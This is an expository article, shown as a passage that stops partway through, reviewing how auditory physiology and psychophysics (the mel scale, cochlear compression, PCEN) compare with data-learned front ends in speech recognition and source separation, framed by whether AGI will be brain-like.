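# Did Neuroscience Drive Progress in Machine Hearing? The Record and What It Implies for Brain-Like AGI

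## How ears hear, how machines hear, and what would count as a contribution

Machine hearing is the work of getting computers to extract useful information from sound. The two tasks that matter most here are speech recognition, which turns recorded speech into text, and source separation, which recovers each individual sound from a recording of several at once. *Machine Hearing* (2010), a paper that introduced the subject as an emerging field, lists other skills that a hearing machine should have, including telling speech from music, judging where a sound comes from, and learning which noises are normal in a place.

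Since the 1980s some engineers have pursued these goals by copying the ear and the auditory brain. Others have trained general-purpose models on more and more recorded sound, with little built-in knowledge of hearing. The record of the two approaches bears on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, will be brain-like. A brain-like AGI would use the same high-level learning algorithms as the human brain, whether engineers copied those algorithms or reinvented them. Some research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, assumes that AGI will be brain-like. That assumption gains some support if neuroscience made machine hearing possible. Judging whether it did requires some anatomy, some signal processing and a definition of what counts as a contribution.

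### From the eardrum to the cortex

Sound is a rapid change in air pressure. It moves the eardrum, and small bones in the middle ear pass the motion to the cochlea, the fluid-filled, snail-shaped part of the inner ear. Along the inside of the cochlea runs a strip called the basilar membrane, which is narrow and stiff at the base and wide and much less stiff at the far end, the apex. A pure tone sets off a wave that grows as it travels along the membrane, peaks at one place and dies away. High tones peak near the base and low tones near the apex. *Signal processing and stimulation potential within the ascending auditory pathway* (Quimby, Wei and colleagues, 2023) gives the human range as about 20 Hz (cycles per second) at the apex to 20,000 Hz at the base.

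Each point on the membrane therefore acts as a filter that responds to one band of frequencies, and the whole membrane acts as a set of filters, or filterbank. Moore (2024), in *The perception of emotion in music by people with hearing loss*, puts the width of these filters at 12 to 13 per cent of their centre frequency, for medium and high frequencies in people with normal hearing. A filter centred on 1,000 Hz is then 120 to 130 Hz wide, and one centred on 4,000 Hz is about 500 Hz wide, so the ear's resolution in hertz is finer at low frequencies than at high ones.

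The cochlea also compresses the range of sound levels. Audible sounds span more than 100 decibels, a power ratio of more than ten billion to one, since every 10 decibels is a tenfold change in power. The cells that turn vibration into nerve signals can handle a range of less than 40 decibels. Outer hair cells, which sit in several rows along the membrane, make up the difference by amplifying weak vibrations by up to about 55 decibels and amplifying less as the sound grows. They act as a fast automatic volume control that works more or less separately in each frequency band. Kondylidis, Vavakou and van der Heijden (2025), in *The spatial buildup of nonlinear compression in the cochlea*, measured vibration at ten positions along a short stretch of the gerbil cochlea while playing two tones 20 Hz apart, which made the sound level rise and fall twenty times a second. Compression accumulated gradually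 along the membrane, even past the point of strongest vibration. They reported data from four animals and describe the mechanism as still poorly understood, so an engineer who copies this stage is copying something physiologists have not fully explained.

A single row of inner hair cells detects the vibration and releases a chemical signal to the fibres of the auditory nerve, about 12 to 15 fibres per cell. The fibres respond with electrical spikes, which carry frequency in two ways. The first is place, because which fibres fire depends on where the membrane is moving. The second is timing. Spikes tend to fall at the same point in each cycle of the wave, which is called phase locking, so a 1,000 Hz tone produces spikes separated by a whole number of milliseconds. Below 300 Hz a fibre fires on almost every cycle, according to *Discrimination of Low-Frequency Tones Employs Temporal Fine Structure*,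 and phase locking weakens between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz.

The upper frequency limit of phase locking in people is unknown, and Moore writes that it may be as high as 8,000 to 10,000 Hz. Verschooten, Desloovere and Joris (2018), in *High-resolution frequency tuning but not temporal coding in the human cochlea*, recorded from the auditory nerves of volunteers with normal hearing and found that human frequency tuning is finer than in the usual laboratory animals but that phase locking is not. This direct evidence counts against the higher figures, though it has evidently not settled the question.

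The signal travels from the auditory nerve through a chain of stations. In the cochlear nucleus, the first stop in the brainstem, several cell types each pick out different aspects of the sound. Signals from the two ears first meet in the superior olivary complex. Cells there compare arrival times, which lets a listener tell that a sound reached the left ear slightly before the right. The inferior colliculus, in the midbrain, combines the outputs of the lower stations and responds to patterns that cross several frequencies. The medial geniculate body, part of the thalamus, relays the result to the auditory cortex. Neurons in the cortex often respond to several related frequencies at once, and they integrate over different spans of time in different areas. Quimby and colleagues note that the map from low to high frequency persists at every level from the cochlea to the primary auditory cortex.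 They also describe signals that travel the other way, from the cortex down to the cochlear nucleus and from the brainstem down to the cochlea. Diagrams that show the auditory system as a one-way pipeline omit this feedback.

### From the microphone to the output

A machine starts from the same pressure changes. A microphone converts them to a voltage, and a converter measures the voltage at regular intervals, 8,000 times a second for telephone speech and often 16,000 for other recordings. The recording can only capture frequencies up to half the sampling rate, because measuring a wave's frequency takes at least two samples per cycle.

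Speech changes too quickly for one frequency analysis of a whole sentence to be much use. Software therefore cuts the samples into short overlapping frames. The textbook chapter *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* describes frames 25 milliseconds long, with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds. At 16,000 samples a second each frame holds 400 samples. A Fourier transform, the general method for expressing a wave as a sum of sine waves, then gives the strength of each frequency within the frame. McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis*, define that strength, for frequency number *k* in a frame of *L* samples, by a formula equivalent to

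$$A_k=\left|\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} h_t\,x_t\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\pi i\,k\,t}{L}\right)\right|$$

Here *x_t* is sample number *t* in the frame, counted from 0, and *h_t* is a window that fades the frame out at its edges. The exponential is a reference wave that completes *k* cycles in one frame. The sum is large when the frame contains that wave, and its values across all *k* form the short-time spectrum. The spectra of successive frames, placed side by side, make a spectrogram, a picture of sound energy over time and frequency. Spectrograms have become the dominant input for deep-learning systems that analyse audio.

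With 400 samples per frame, the analysis points are 40 Hz apart at every frequency, unlike in the cochlea. Most front ends (the first stage of a hearing system, which turns the wave into numbers for later stages) then move closer to the cochlea's spacing by pooling the points into perhaps 80 or 128 bands, narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. The bands usually follow the mel scale, a frequency scale fitted to listeners' judgements of pitch. Front ends also take the logarithm of the energy in each band, and the result is the log-mel spectrogram. *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* gives two reasons for the logarithm. Human response to sound level is roughly logarithmic, and a logarithm also makes the features less sensitive to a speaker moving towards or away from the microphone. The second reason would hold even if nobody had ever studied an ear, and this overlap between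 biological and engineering reasons makes credit hard to assign.

The two routes differ in how they handle timing. The vertical bars in the formula keep the size of each component and discard its phase. Stern points out in *Applying physiologically-motivated models of auditory processing to automatic speech recognition* that conventional features measure short-time energy in each band, which corresponds more closely to how often nerve fibres fire than to when.

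The features go into a model, today nearly always an artificial neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections whose strengths, called weights, change during training. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses OpenAI's recogniser Whisper as an example. Its first layers slide small learned filters along the log-mel spectrogram, each spanning three frames, or a little over 40 milliseconds of sound. An encoder turns the result into a sequence of internal vectors, and a decoder produces the text piece by piece. A separator outputs sound instead of text. Many separators compute a time-frequency mask, a grid of values that keeps or suppresses each small patch of the spectrogram, and then convert the result back into a waveform. Some recognisers and separators skip the fixed front end and start from the raw waveform.

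### Two scores

Word error rate (WER) is the standard score for recognisers. A program lines up the machine's transcript with a correct one, the reference, using as few edits as possible, and counts substituted words (*S*), deleted words (*D*) and inserted words (*I*). With *N* words in the reference,

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Suppose someone says "please turn the kitchen light off before you go out" and the machine prints "please turn the chicken light off before go out now". "Chicken" is a substitution, the missing "you" is a deletion and "now" is an insertion. Three errors in ten spoken words make a WER of 30 per cent. Lower is better, and a transcript with more inserted words than correct ones scores above 100 per cent, as *Too Good to Be True* (2026) notes.

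The score has known weaknesses. It weights every edit equally, regardless of the effect on meaning. *mu-bench* (2026) uses the example "this is a cat": a recogniser that outputs "this is the cat" and one that outputs "this is a cap" both score 25 per cent. Evaluators also have to normalise the text first, so that "I'm" matches "I am" and an "um" doesn't count as an error, and different normalisation rules give different scores.

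A difference in WER may also have little to do with hearing. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) breaks down the errors of current dictation systems. On English in a quiet room, the system listed as Gemini had 2.1 per cent wrong words, 1.1 per cent missing and 3.7 per cent extra, while Gemini Smart had 1.9, 1.3 and 0.7. The difference of three percentage points in the totals comes entirely from extra words. The reference was the script, so a filler that the speaker actually said could count as an error.

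Word error rates from different kinds of recordings are not comparable. Jurafsky and Martin give rough figures from around 2023 and 2024 of 1.4 per cent for clean audiobooks, 5.8 per cent for telephone calls between strangers, and 25.5 per cent for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones.

For separators the usual score is the scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio, or SI-SDR, in decibels. It compares the machine's estimate *ŝ* with the true source *s*, sample by sample, so it needs a recording of the source alone. Researchers generally get one by mixing clean recordings themselves. Le Roux, Wisdom and colleagues (2018), in *SDR*, define it as

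$$\text{SI-SDR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\lVert \alpha s\rVert^2}{\lVert \alpha s-\hat s\rVert^2},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\hat s\cdot s}{\lVert s\rVert^2}$$

The factor *α* scales the volume of the true source to best match the estimate. The top of the fraction is the energy of the scaled source, and the bottom is the energy of what remains after subtracting the scaled source from the estimate.

For example, suppose a source has four samples, *s* = (2, −2, 2, −2), and its estimate is *ŝ* = (1.1, −0.9, 0.9, −1.1). The product *ŝ · s* is 8 and the energy of *s* is 16, so *α* is 0.5 and *αs* is (1, −1, 1, −1), with energy 4. The leftover has magnitude 0.1 at every sample, so its energy is 0.04. The ratio of the two energies is 100, which makes the SI-SDR 20 decibels. The ordinary signal-to-noise ratio, which is computed without rescaling, is only about 6 decibels, mostly because the estimate has half the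 source's amplitude.

Le Roux and colleagues wanted the rescaling because a change in volume alone could raise the ordinary ratio without making the sound any cleaner. If speech and noise are mixed at equal power, or 0 decibels, halving the mixture's volume raises the ratio by 3 decibels. An older score in a widely used toolkit had a worse fault, because it used a filter to adjust the reference to suit each estimate. When the researchers filtered out most of a speech signal's spectrum, the older score was still 11.6 decibels, while SI-SDR was −4.7. Papers in the field had been claiming progress on differences of 0.1 decibel.

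SI-SDR also has limits. *Voice Signal Processing for Machine Learning. The Case of Speaker Isolation* (2024) explains that it is computed over the whole recording at once, so one brief distortion can drag the score down while hardly affecting whether a listener understands the words. Many separators are also trained to maximize SI-SDR and later ranked by it. Papers mostly report the improvement over the unprocessed mixture, not the raw value.

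### Four ways to borrow from hearing

Borrowing here means deliberately using a finding about ears or brains in a design. Engineers have done this in four ways, which should be judged separately.

The most literal way to use neuroscience is to simulate physiology with an auditory model, a computation that reproduces measured behaviour of the cochlea, the auditory nerve or the auditory brain. Stern lists the behaviour that designers have usually tried to reproduce: frequency tuning, phase locking, the S-shaped relation between sound level and firing rate, the burst of extra firing when a sound begins, and the way energy at one frequency suppresses the response to another. Success with such a model would be the clearest evidence that neuroscience contributed, because nobody would arrive at those details without the physiology.

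A simpler approach is to take a constant or limit measured in listeners and build it into otherwise ordinary signal processing. The mel scale is the best-known example. Hermansky (1997), in *Should recognizers have ears?*, favoured this kind of selective borrowing over blindly using scattered facts about hearing. He thought perception was worth imitating because it can suppress parts of the speech message, for example through its limited frequency resolution. Hermansky and Pavel (1995) had been blunter in *Psychophysics of Speech Engineering Systems*, writing that copying nature without understanding the mechanisms had frequently failed. The psychology of perception deserves at least as much credit as neuroscience for measured constants, since experimenters only have to ask people what they hear.

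Engineers can also borrow an organising idea and implement it with any mathematics. Listeners separate a mixture of sounds by grouping the parts that come from the same source, and they can attend to one voice among several. A program can do something that fits either description without resembling a neuron. Such cases are hard to judge because a capable engineer might have thought of grouping without reading any psychology.

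The last kind is the use of artificial neural networks at all. These descend from simplified accounts of nerve cells in general, and nothing in them is specific to hearing.

Convergence happens when a trained system comes to resemble the brain even though nobody designed it to copy the brain. *Perceptual Properties of Current Speech Recognition Technology* makes a looser, related argument that engineering techniques already in wide use often turn out to be consistent with known properties of human hearing. Neuroscience gets no credit for the design in either case. Convergence still matters for the larger question because engineers could build a brain-like AGI without copying the brain, and that would be more likely if independent designs in a field kept coming to resemble the brain.

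### What "drove progress" would mean

An idea can come from hearing science, sit in a working product and still have contributed nothing to how well the product works. Three tests help to separate the cases:

1. Is the idea in today's best systems?
2. Does performance fall when engineers replace it with something that owes nothing to hearing?
3. Was it a step that later systems were built on?

The easiest test is whether the best systems still use an idea, but passing it is little evidence that the idea drove progress, since a component can survive from habit or because existing software depends on it. Replacing the component gives much better evidence, if the rest of the system and the training data stay the same. The result can change with scale. For example, a built-in assumption that helps a small model trained on ten hours of speech may do nothing for a large one trained on a hundred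 thousand. The historical test, whether the field would have taken longer without the idea, can also credit ideas that mattered but were later dropped. It is the hardest to settle because nobody can rerun the history without the idea. An idea that passes all three tests has a strong claim to have driven progress.

The verdict on neuroscience as a whole depends heavily on whether neural networks count as borrowing, because almost every leading recogniser and separator is one. If they count, neuroscience passes the first test at once and has a good claim on the others, whatever became of the models of the ear. Otherwise, its case rests on front ends, grouping ideas and a few constants. Respectable sources disagree. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) traces the line from early theoretical neurons to the perceptron, the first trainable classifier of this type, and *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026)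 includes an essay by the neuroscientist and AI researcher Blake Richards that describes the whole tradition as directly inspired by the brain. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) agrees about the units and the weights but calls the standard training method biologically implausible. Which of these should weigh more depends on what the networks contributed to speech recognition, and the section on recognisers trained on data settles the dispute for that field.

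## Frequency scales taken from hearing, and filters learned from data

Most front ends still use the mel scale, which engineers took from an experiment on listeners. If hearing science has a lasting place in machine hearing, the mel scale is a likely example. Its contribution is also unusually easy to test, because an engineer can swap the front end and leave the rest of the system unchanged.

In 1937 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens and two colleagues asked listeners to judge distances in pitch, and built from the answers a scale on which equal steps sound equal. The name comes from the word "melody", according to *From Spikes to Speech* (2025). Researchers have revised the scale several times since, and a widely used version is

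$$m=2595\,\log_{10}\!\left(1+\frac{f}{700}\right)$$

where *f* is the frequency in hertz and *m* is the same frequency in mels. The constants put 1,000 Hz at almost exactly 1,000 mels. Going from 200 to 300 Hz takes *m* from 283 to 402, so a step of 100 Hz is worth about 119 mels there. Going from 4,000 to 4,100 Hz takes *m* from 2,146 to 2,170, so the same step is worth about 24. Well below 700 Hz the scale is nearly linear, and well above it each doubling of frequency adds about 780 mels.

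The mel scale is based on listeners' reports, while the Greenwood scale is based on anatomy and follows the place along the basilar membrane that responds to each frequency. *Low-Level Physiological Implications of End-to-End Learning of Speech Recognition* (Coppieters de Gibson and Garner, 2022) places the Bark and ERB scales somewhere between the two. Both come from measurements of how wide a band of frequencies the ear treats as a unit. Speech engineers mostly settled on mel, the furthest of the four from the anatomy.

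### From sound to cepstral coefficients

In 1980 Steven Davis and Paul Mermelstein compared several ways of describing speech to a word recogniser. The winner, mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), became the standard input to speech recognisers for about three decades. ("Cepstral" comes from "cepstrum", which is "spectrum" with its first four letters reversed.) The recipe has five steps:

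1. Cut the recording into short overlapping frames.
2. Take the Fourier transform of each frame and square the magnitudes, which gives the power $A_k^2$ at each frequency number *k*.
3. Pool the powers with triangular filters. The centres of the triangles lie equal distances apart in mels, and each triangle falls to zero at the centres of its two neighbours. If $H_j(k)$ is the weight that filter *j* gives to frequency *k*, the energy in band *j* is $E_j=\sum_k H_j(k)\,A_k^2$.
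4. Take the logarithm of each band's energy.
5. Apply a cosine transform across the *M* bands, $c_n=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log(E_j)\cos\!\left[\frac{\pi n}{M}\left(j-\tfrac12\right)\right]$, and keep roughly the first dozen values of *n*.

With 40 filters between 0 and 8,000 Hz, the centres are a little under 60 Hz apart near 200 Hz and about 290 Hz apart near 4,000 Hz. The last step takes the curve of one frame's log energies, from low bands to high, and expresses it as a sum of cosines. The cosines that vary slowly across the bands describe the curve's broad outline, which depends mainly on the shape of the speaker's mouth and throat, and the fast ones describe fine ripples, many of which come from the pitch of the voice. Dropping the fast ones leaves a dozen numbers that describe the smooth outline.

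In mel filterbank features, only the spacing of the filters comes clearly from studies of human listeners. Frames and Fourier transforms are general signal processing, and the triangular filter shape is chosen for convenience. As the last section described, the logarithm is justified partly by how people perceive loudness and partly by insensitivity to volume. Even the widening of the filters has a reason outside hearing. Playing a recording 1 per cent faster moves a component at 200 Hz by 2 Hz and one at 4,000 Hz by 40 Hz, and filters that widen with frequency absorb both shifts. Robertson, Penn and Wang (2019), in *Exploring spectro-temporal features in end-to-end convolutional neural networks*, note that mel filterbank features are provably robust to small distortions of this sort.

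The cosine transform suited the statistical models that recognisers soon adopted, which represented each speech sound by a mixture of Gaussians (bell-shaped distributions in many dimensions). Describing how 40 band energies vary together takes 820 numbers per Gaussian, but only 40 if the energies vary independently. Neighbouring mel bands overlap and their energies rise and fall together, so the band energies are far from independent. The cepstral coefficients that the transform produces come close to being independent.

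Neural networks removed this reason for using the cosine transform. A network does not need its inputs to vary independently, and the transform is only a fixed set of weighted sums, which a first layer could learn if they helped. The transform is also a drawback for networks that look for local patterns. When a resonance of the vocal tract shifts slightly, the mel spectrogram changes only in a few neighbouring bands, but most of the cepstral coefficients change. In 2012 Abdel-rahman Mohamed, Geoffrey Hinton and Gerald Penn compared the two inputs on phone recognition, the task of labelling individual speech sounds, and their networks did better with mel band energies.

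Engineers building a full recogniser later made the same choice in *End-to-end training of a large vocabulary end-to-end speech recognition system* (2019). Mel band energies beat MFCCs on LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, most clearly on the harder test recordings. The mel features also used a power function instead of the logarithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cosine transform.

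Mel filters remained in use after neural networks arrived. They reduce the 201 distinct frequency points of a 400-sample frame to about 80 numbers with very little computation, and networks gave nobody a reason to remove them. *A Temporal-Envelope Frontend with Learnable Per-Channel Energy Normalization* (Ahadzi, Pandey and Kinnunen, 2026) describes Whisper's standard input as frames, a spectrum, 80 triangular mel filters and a logarithm. The only later steps are clipping values more than 80 decibels below the loudest point and rescaling the rest. The mel scale is therefore a contribution by the easiest test, use in current systems. Attempts to replace it with learned filters bear on the harder question of whether anything is lost without it.

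### Filters learned from the waveform

A digital filter slides a short list of weights along a waveform, multiplies them by the samples at each position, and adds up the products. The first layer of a convolutional network does the same thing, so training it on raw waveforms can turn it into a filterbank.

Early attempts to learn filters from raw audio fell short of precomputed spectrograms. In *EfficientLEAF*, Schlüter and Gutenbrunner (2022) attribute the later improvement to larger datasets and models. In 2015, Tara Sainath and colleagues at Google trained a recogniser on the raw waveform of more than 2,000 hours of speech, and it matched one working from log-mel features. Feeding the network both inputs cut the word error rate by a further 3 per cent in relative terms, for example from 10 per cent to 9.7. So a network can do without the mel scale, but Sainath's team needed a great deal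 of speech just to match the performance of log-mel features.

Neil Zeghidour and colleagues then tried smaller learnable replacements for the mel filters. *End-to-End Speech Recognition From the Raw Waveform* (2018) compared two learnable filterbanks with mel filters on recordings of people reading the *Wall Street Journal*. One used gammatone filters, whose shape hearing researchers had fitted to the ear's responses, and the other came from a mathematical approximation to mel filters. Both gave a lower word error rate than the mel baseline with the same number of filters and the same network, even though engineers had heavily tuned mel features for this task.

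Other designs restrict what the network may learn. Forty unrestricted filters of 401 samples have 16,040 weights. SincNet, which Mirco Ravanelli and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2018, gives each filter a flat-topped passband and learns two numbers for it, the lower edge and the width. The whole bank then has 80. A Google team that included Zeghidour extended learning to the rest of the front end in *LEAF* (2021). Its filters have a bell-shaped frequency response (engineers call them Gabor filters), and training also sets the smoothing over time and the compression. For compression LEAF uses per-channel energy normalisation, or PCEN:

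$$\text{PCEN}(t)=\left(\frac{E(t)}{(\varepsilon+M(t))^{\alpha}}+\delta\right)^{r}-\delta^{r},\qquad M(t)=(1-s)\,M(t-1)+s\,E(t)$$

*E(t)* is the energy of one band in frame *t*, and *M(t)* is a running average of that band's recent energy. Training sets *s*, *α*, *δ* and *r* separately for each band, while *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If *α* is 1 and the speaker's energy doubles permanently, *E* doubles at once and *M* soon follows, so their ratio returns to its old value. PCEN therefore acts as an automatic volume control in each frequency band, much as the outer hair cells do. Richard Lyon, an engineer known for his models of the cochlea, was one of its inventors.

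LEAF's developers reported that it beat fixed mel features, SincNet and Zeghidour's earlier filterbank across eight classification tasks. Schlüter and Gutenbrunner set out to make it faster and ended up doubting that anyone needed it. Their version matched LEAF's accuracy at 3 per cent of the computing cost. On six tasks, though, neither version consistently beat a fixed mel filterbank:

| Task | LEAF accuracy (%) | Fixed mel accuracy (%) |
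|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands | 95.1 | 95.1 |
| Language spoken | 91.5 | 85.6 |
| Emotion in speech | 50.2 | 58.8 |
| Musical instrument | 69.2 | 72.1 |
| Musical pitch | 92.2 | 91.9 |
| Bird species | 42.3 | 39.9 |

LEAF's one large win, on language identification, reversed on the validation data, where LEAF scored 74.2 and mel scored 79.8. The difference from the original result came partly from the learning rate, which the LEAF team had kept constant. When Schlüter and Gutenbrunner lowered it as progress stalled, every front end improved and most of LEAF's advantage disappeared. The fixed mel front end also ran more than 300 times faster than the original LEAF.

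The shape of the filters seems to matter little too. Robertson and colleagues kept the mel spacing but replaced the triangular filters with Gabor or gammatone filters, and saw no significant change in phone error. Gammatone filters copy the ear more faithfully, so on this evidence greater fidelity did not help.

### Where learned filters settle

Coppieters de Gibson and Garner trained SincNet on phone recognition, starting 30 filters from the mel, Bark, ERB or Greenwood scale, and measured where the narrow filters ended up. The filters that began on the mel scale stayed near it. Those that began on the Bark and Greenwood scales finished closer to mel than to where they started, and the ERB filters finished about equally close to mel and Bark. These results come close to showing that networks starting from other scales consistently arrive at the mel scale, which would be a small case of convergence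 and a good argument that the scale suits speech itself.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the researchers counted only narrow filters, using an ad hoc rule to discard the wide ones that overlapped them. Second, all four scales compress high frequencies, and mel is the closest of the four to equal spacing in hertz. The filters did move away from the cochlea's frequency map, but a drift towards mel from the other three scales could as easily be a drift towards equal spacing, and the experiment had no linear starting point to distinguish the two.

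The network kept producing wide filters, and they reduced errors. With 30 narrow filters held fixed, the phone error rate was 18.0 per cent. Adding 16 fixed wide filters brought it to 17.7, and training all the filters brought it to 17.5. Coppieters de Gibson and Garner suggest that wide filters pick out voiced sounds such as vowels. The harmonics of a voice add up in step, so *N* of them give *N* times the amplitude of one, while *N* components of noise add up at random and give only about √*N* times. Coppieters de Gibson and Garner know of no structure in the cochlea that works like a wide filter, and speculate that the midbrain may do this filtering.

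Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023), in *Learnable Frontends That Do Not Learn*, trained LEAF's filters from a linear spacing as well as from mel, Bark and random ones, on two tasks, detecting speech in noise and identifying 397 bird species. They measured how far each filter moved on a scale from 0, for no change, to 1, for no remaining overlap with its starting point. On speech detection the average movement was 0.07 from the linear start, 0.10 from Bark and 0.13 from mel. Even the random filters, a deliberately bad choice, moved only 0.23 and did worse than the others. On birds the filters moved further, but the overall layout stayed recognisable except from the random start, which drifted towards linear spacing.

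Filters that stay near the mel scale during training don't necessarily show that the mel scale is the right one. Anderson and colleagues found that filters that started on the linear scale also stayed near it, so they attribute the lack of movement to the training procedure. Schlüter and Gutenbrunner had also found that filters barely moved. When they raised the learning rate for the front end, some of its parameters settled on new values, but accuracy fell.

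Starting the filters on a linear scale also gave the best results of the four starting points on both tasks. When the filters were learned, the linear start identified 73.4 per cent of bird recordings correctly, against 71.8 for mel. On speech detection, its F1 score, which balances missed speech against false alarms, was 0.862, against 0.858 for mel. It also beat mel when the filters stayed fixed. However, an ordinary log-mel spectrogram had the best score on the other speech-detection measure, 0.881 against 0.858 for the linear start. Still, these results don't suggest that speech detection needs the mel scale.

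Filters move much further when the network learns without labels. Yadav and Zeghidour (2022), in *Learning neural audio features without supervision*, first trained networks on labelled clips from AudioSet, a large collection of everyday sounds, and found that LEAF tied with fixed mel features. They then trained the same networks to recognise whether two snippets came from the same clip, which needs no labels, and used the frozen networks to classify 35 spoken commands. LEAF scored about 75 per cent and fixed mel features 61. LEAF's filters moved to an almost linear scale, and starting them at random positions worked slightly better than starting them on the mel scale.

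With PCEN frozen, LEAF's score fell to between 57 and 64 per cent, roughly level with the fixed mel features. Most of the gain therefore depended on learning the compression, and the new filter positions contributed little, so the drift is weaker evidence against the mel scale than it looks.

### Front ends that adjust to the sound

These learned filters all stay fixed after training, whereas the ear adjusts its amplification from moment to moment. Two front ends from 2025 copy this adjustment.

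In *Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?*, Zhang, Wickramasinghe and colleagues (2025) tested Ada-FE, which passes sound through 40 fixed filters and then a layer of adjustable ones. The adjustable filters change their sharpness every 11 milliseconds. A loud frame makes a filter broader and less sensitive, and a quiet one makes it narrower and more sensitive, roughly as in the cochlea. Ada-FE makes these adjustments partly with a hand-written rule based on the energy in each band and partly with a small neural network that takes in the previous frame's output. The filters use a hertz scale, so Ada-FE imitates how the ear adjusts to loudness but not its frequency scale.

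In the team's tests, Ada-FE outperformed LEAF on all eight datasets with each of two classifiers. With the stronger classifier, accuracy on environmental sounds rose from 51.2 per cent with LEAF to 64.8 with Ada-FE. It also rose from 47.9 to 54.8 on one set of music genres and from 51.1 to 58.0 on one set of emotional speech. The gains were smaller on spoken commands (89.9 to 90.8) and on identifying which of 1,251 speakers was talking after training on one-second clips (36.9 to 39.0). Turning the adaptation off lowered accuracy on environmental sounds by 15 points.

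These margins are weaker evidence than they appear, because the comparison with LEAF left out a fixed mel baseline trained in the same way. Schlüter and Gutenbrunner had used the same type of classifier and the same split of the spoken-command data, and their fixed mel features scored 95.1 per cent, well above Ada-FE's 90.8. Their mel result for emotional speech, 58.8 per cent, also matches Ada-FE's on a nearly identical split. The LEAF model that Ada-FE beat may have been badly trained. On environmental sounds, a large network pretrained on other recordings and images reached 93.9 per cent.

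The ear also played a smaller role in Ada-FE's design than the system's origin suggests. With the stronger classifier, removing the hand-written rule modelled on the cochlea and letting the small network control everything raised accuracy on six of the eight datasets. The general idea of a front end that adjusts itself came from hearing, but the details worked better when they were learned.

Meng, Sethu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Per-Channel Energy Normalization Front-End for Robust Audio Signal Processing*, kept the filters fixed on the mel scale and made the compression adaptive instead. A small recurrent network resets two PCEN parameters for every frame and band. They tested it on four classification tasks, with clean recordings and with a mixture in which some clips had background voices, music or sudden changes in loudness. This table sets their adaptive version beside the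 same front end with every setting fixed:

| Task | Clean, fixed (%) | Clean, adaptive (%) | Mixed, fixed (%) | Mixed, adaptive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental sounds | 55.8 | 61.3 | 40.0 | 55.8 |
| Music genre | 47.9 | 48.6 | 43.1 | 46.5 |
| Emotion in speech | 50.9 | 59.3 | 44.0 | 52.0 |
| Speaker identity | 41.3 | 49.8 | 40.7 | 49.4 |

The improvement on environmental sounds nearly triples under difficult conditions, where one would expect a volume control to help. Ordinary PCEN, learned once and then frozen, was worse than the fixed settings at identifying speakers, at 35.5 per cent on clean audio. The adaptation seems to do something that a single set of learned constants cannot. But this study also lacks a log-mel baseline, and neither study tested transcription.

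Ahadzi and colleagues tested transcription on children's speech, which recognisers handle poorly. They built on evidence that listeners can understand speech almost perfectly from the slow rises and falls of loudness, called envelopes, in as few as three frequency bands. Their front end splits the waveform with 80 mel-spaced filters, extracts each band's envelope, smooths away fluctuations faster than 25 Hz and applies a learned PCEN. They trained it together with the small version of Whisper on 136 hours of tutoring sessions.

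After the same extra training, Whisper with its usual log-mel input had a word error rate of 13.16 per cent. Replacing the mel spectrogram with envelopes lowered the rate to 11.99 per cent. A standard statistical normalisation of each band lowered it to 11.47, and the learned PCEN to 11.08. This is the best evidence in the group for borrowing from hearing, because the baseline is fair and the task is real speech recognition. The envelopes account for a little over half of the gain. The filters that worked best had flat tops and steep sides. Gabor filters, which resemble the ear's more closely, had an error rate of 11.71 per cent. Ahadzi and colleagues have not yet tried larger models.

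### Swapping the front end under a finished recogniser

An experiment unrelated to hearing suggests that model size matters a great deal. In *MelT*, Camargo (2026) wanted a front end that runs faster on graphics processors. The usual method computes evenly spaced frequency points and then pools them into mel bands. MelT computes a single Fourier sum at the centre of each mel band and skips the pooling, so the whole calculation is one matrix multiplication. It ran 1.6 to 3.3 times faster on four processors, from a phone chip to a data-centre card.

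To check that the shortcut did no harm, Camargo placed MelT in front of finished Whisper models without retraining them and had them transcribe 2,620 LibriSpeech recordings by 40 speakers:

| Whisper model | WER, standard input (%) | WER, MelT input (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 9.66 | 12.13 | +2.5 |
| Base | 6.84 | 8.51 | +1.7 |
| Small | 4.93 | 5.56 | +0.6 |
| Medium | 4.48 | 4.52 | +0.04 |
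| Large (version 1) | 4.20 | 4.16 | −0.04 |

The two smallest models got clearly worse. The next size, small, was also reliably worse, but stayed within one percentage point. From the medium size upward, the error rates were statistically equivalent, with the plausible range of differences well inside one point. The features differed considerably, with a similarity of 0.84, where 1 means identical in shape. Camargo's explanation is that the two inputs differ mostly by a scale and an offset in each band, which a large network can ignore.

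MelT keeps the mel spacing, so it is not a test of the scale. It does remove another feature the standard front end shares with the ear, bands that get wider as frequency rises. Each Fourier sum over a 25-millisecond frame picks up energy from a band of the same narrow width, well under 100 Hz at half power, whatever its centre frequency. Near 4,000 Hz the centres are roughly 140 Hz apart, so MelT loses some of the energy between them. The larger Whisper models did just as well without that energy, at least on clean audiobooks, but the same can't be assumed for noisy recordings without a test.

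The trend with model size also limits how far the result on children's speech generalizes. A small model gains or loses a point or two from its front end, but a larger one may gain much less.

### The scale itself

Testing whether the mel scale matters requires training a new recogniser on each scale, with the same data and the same number of bands. Changing the scale in an already trained recogniser would not show this, because the recogniser has learned to use the original bands. Whisper was trained on 80 mel bands, and if band 40 covered a different range of frequencies, the model would fail for that reason alone.

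In *Cross-Cultural Bias in Mel-Scale Representations*, Chauhan and Pundhir (2026) trained a 5-million-parameter network on 11 languages with each of seven front ends. They hypothesised that mel filters are too coarse between 200 and 500 Hz, where the pitch movements that distinguish words in languages such as Mandarin and Vietnamese occur. For five tonal languages, the error rate was 31.2 per cent with mel filters, 27.2 with Bark, 26.4 with ERB and 25.8 with LEAF. For six non-tonal European languages, the error rates with these four front ends were within 1.2 percentage points of one another.

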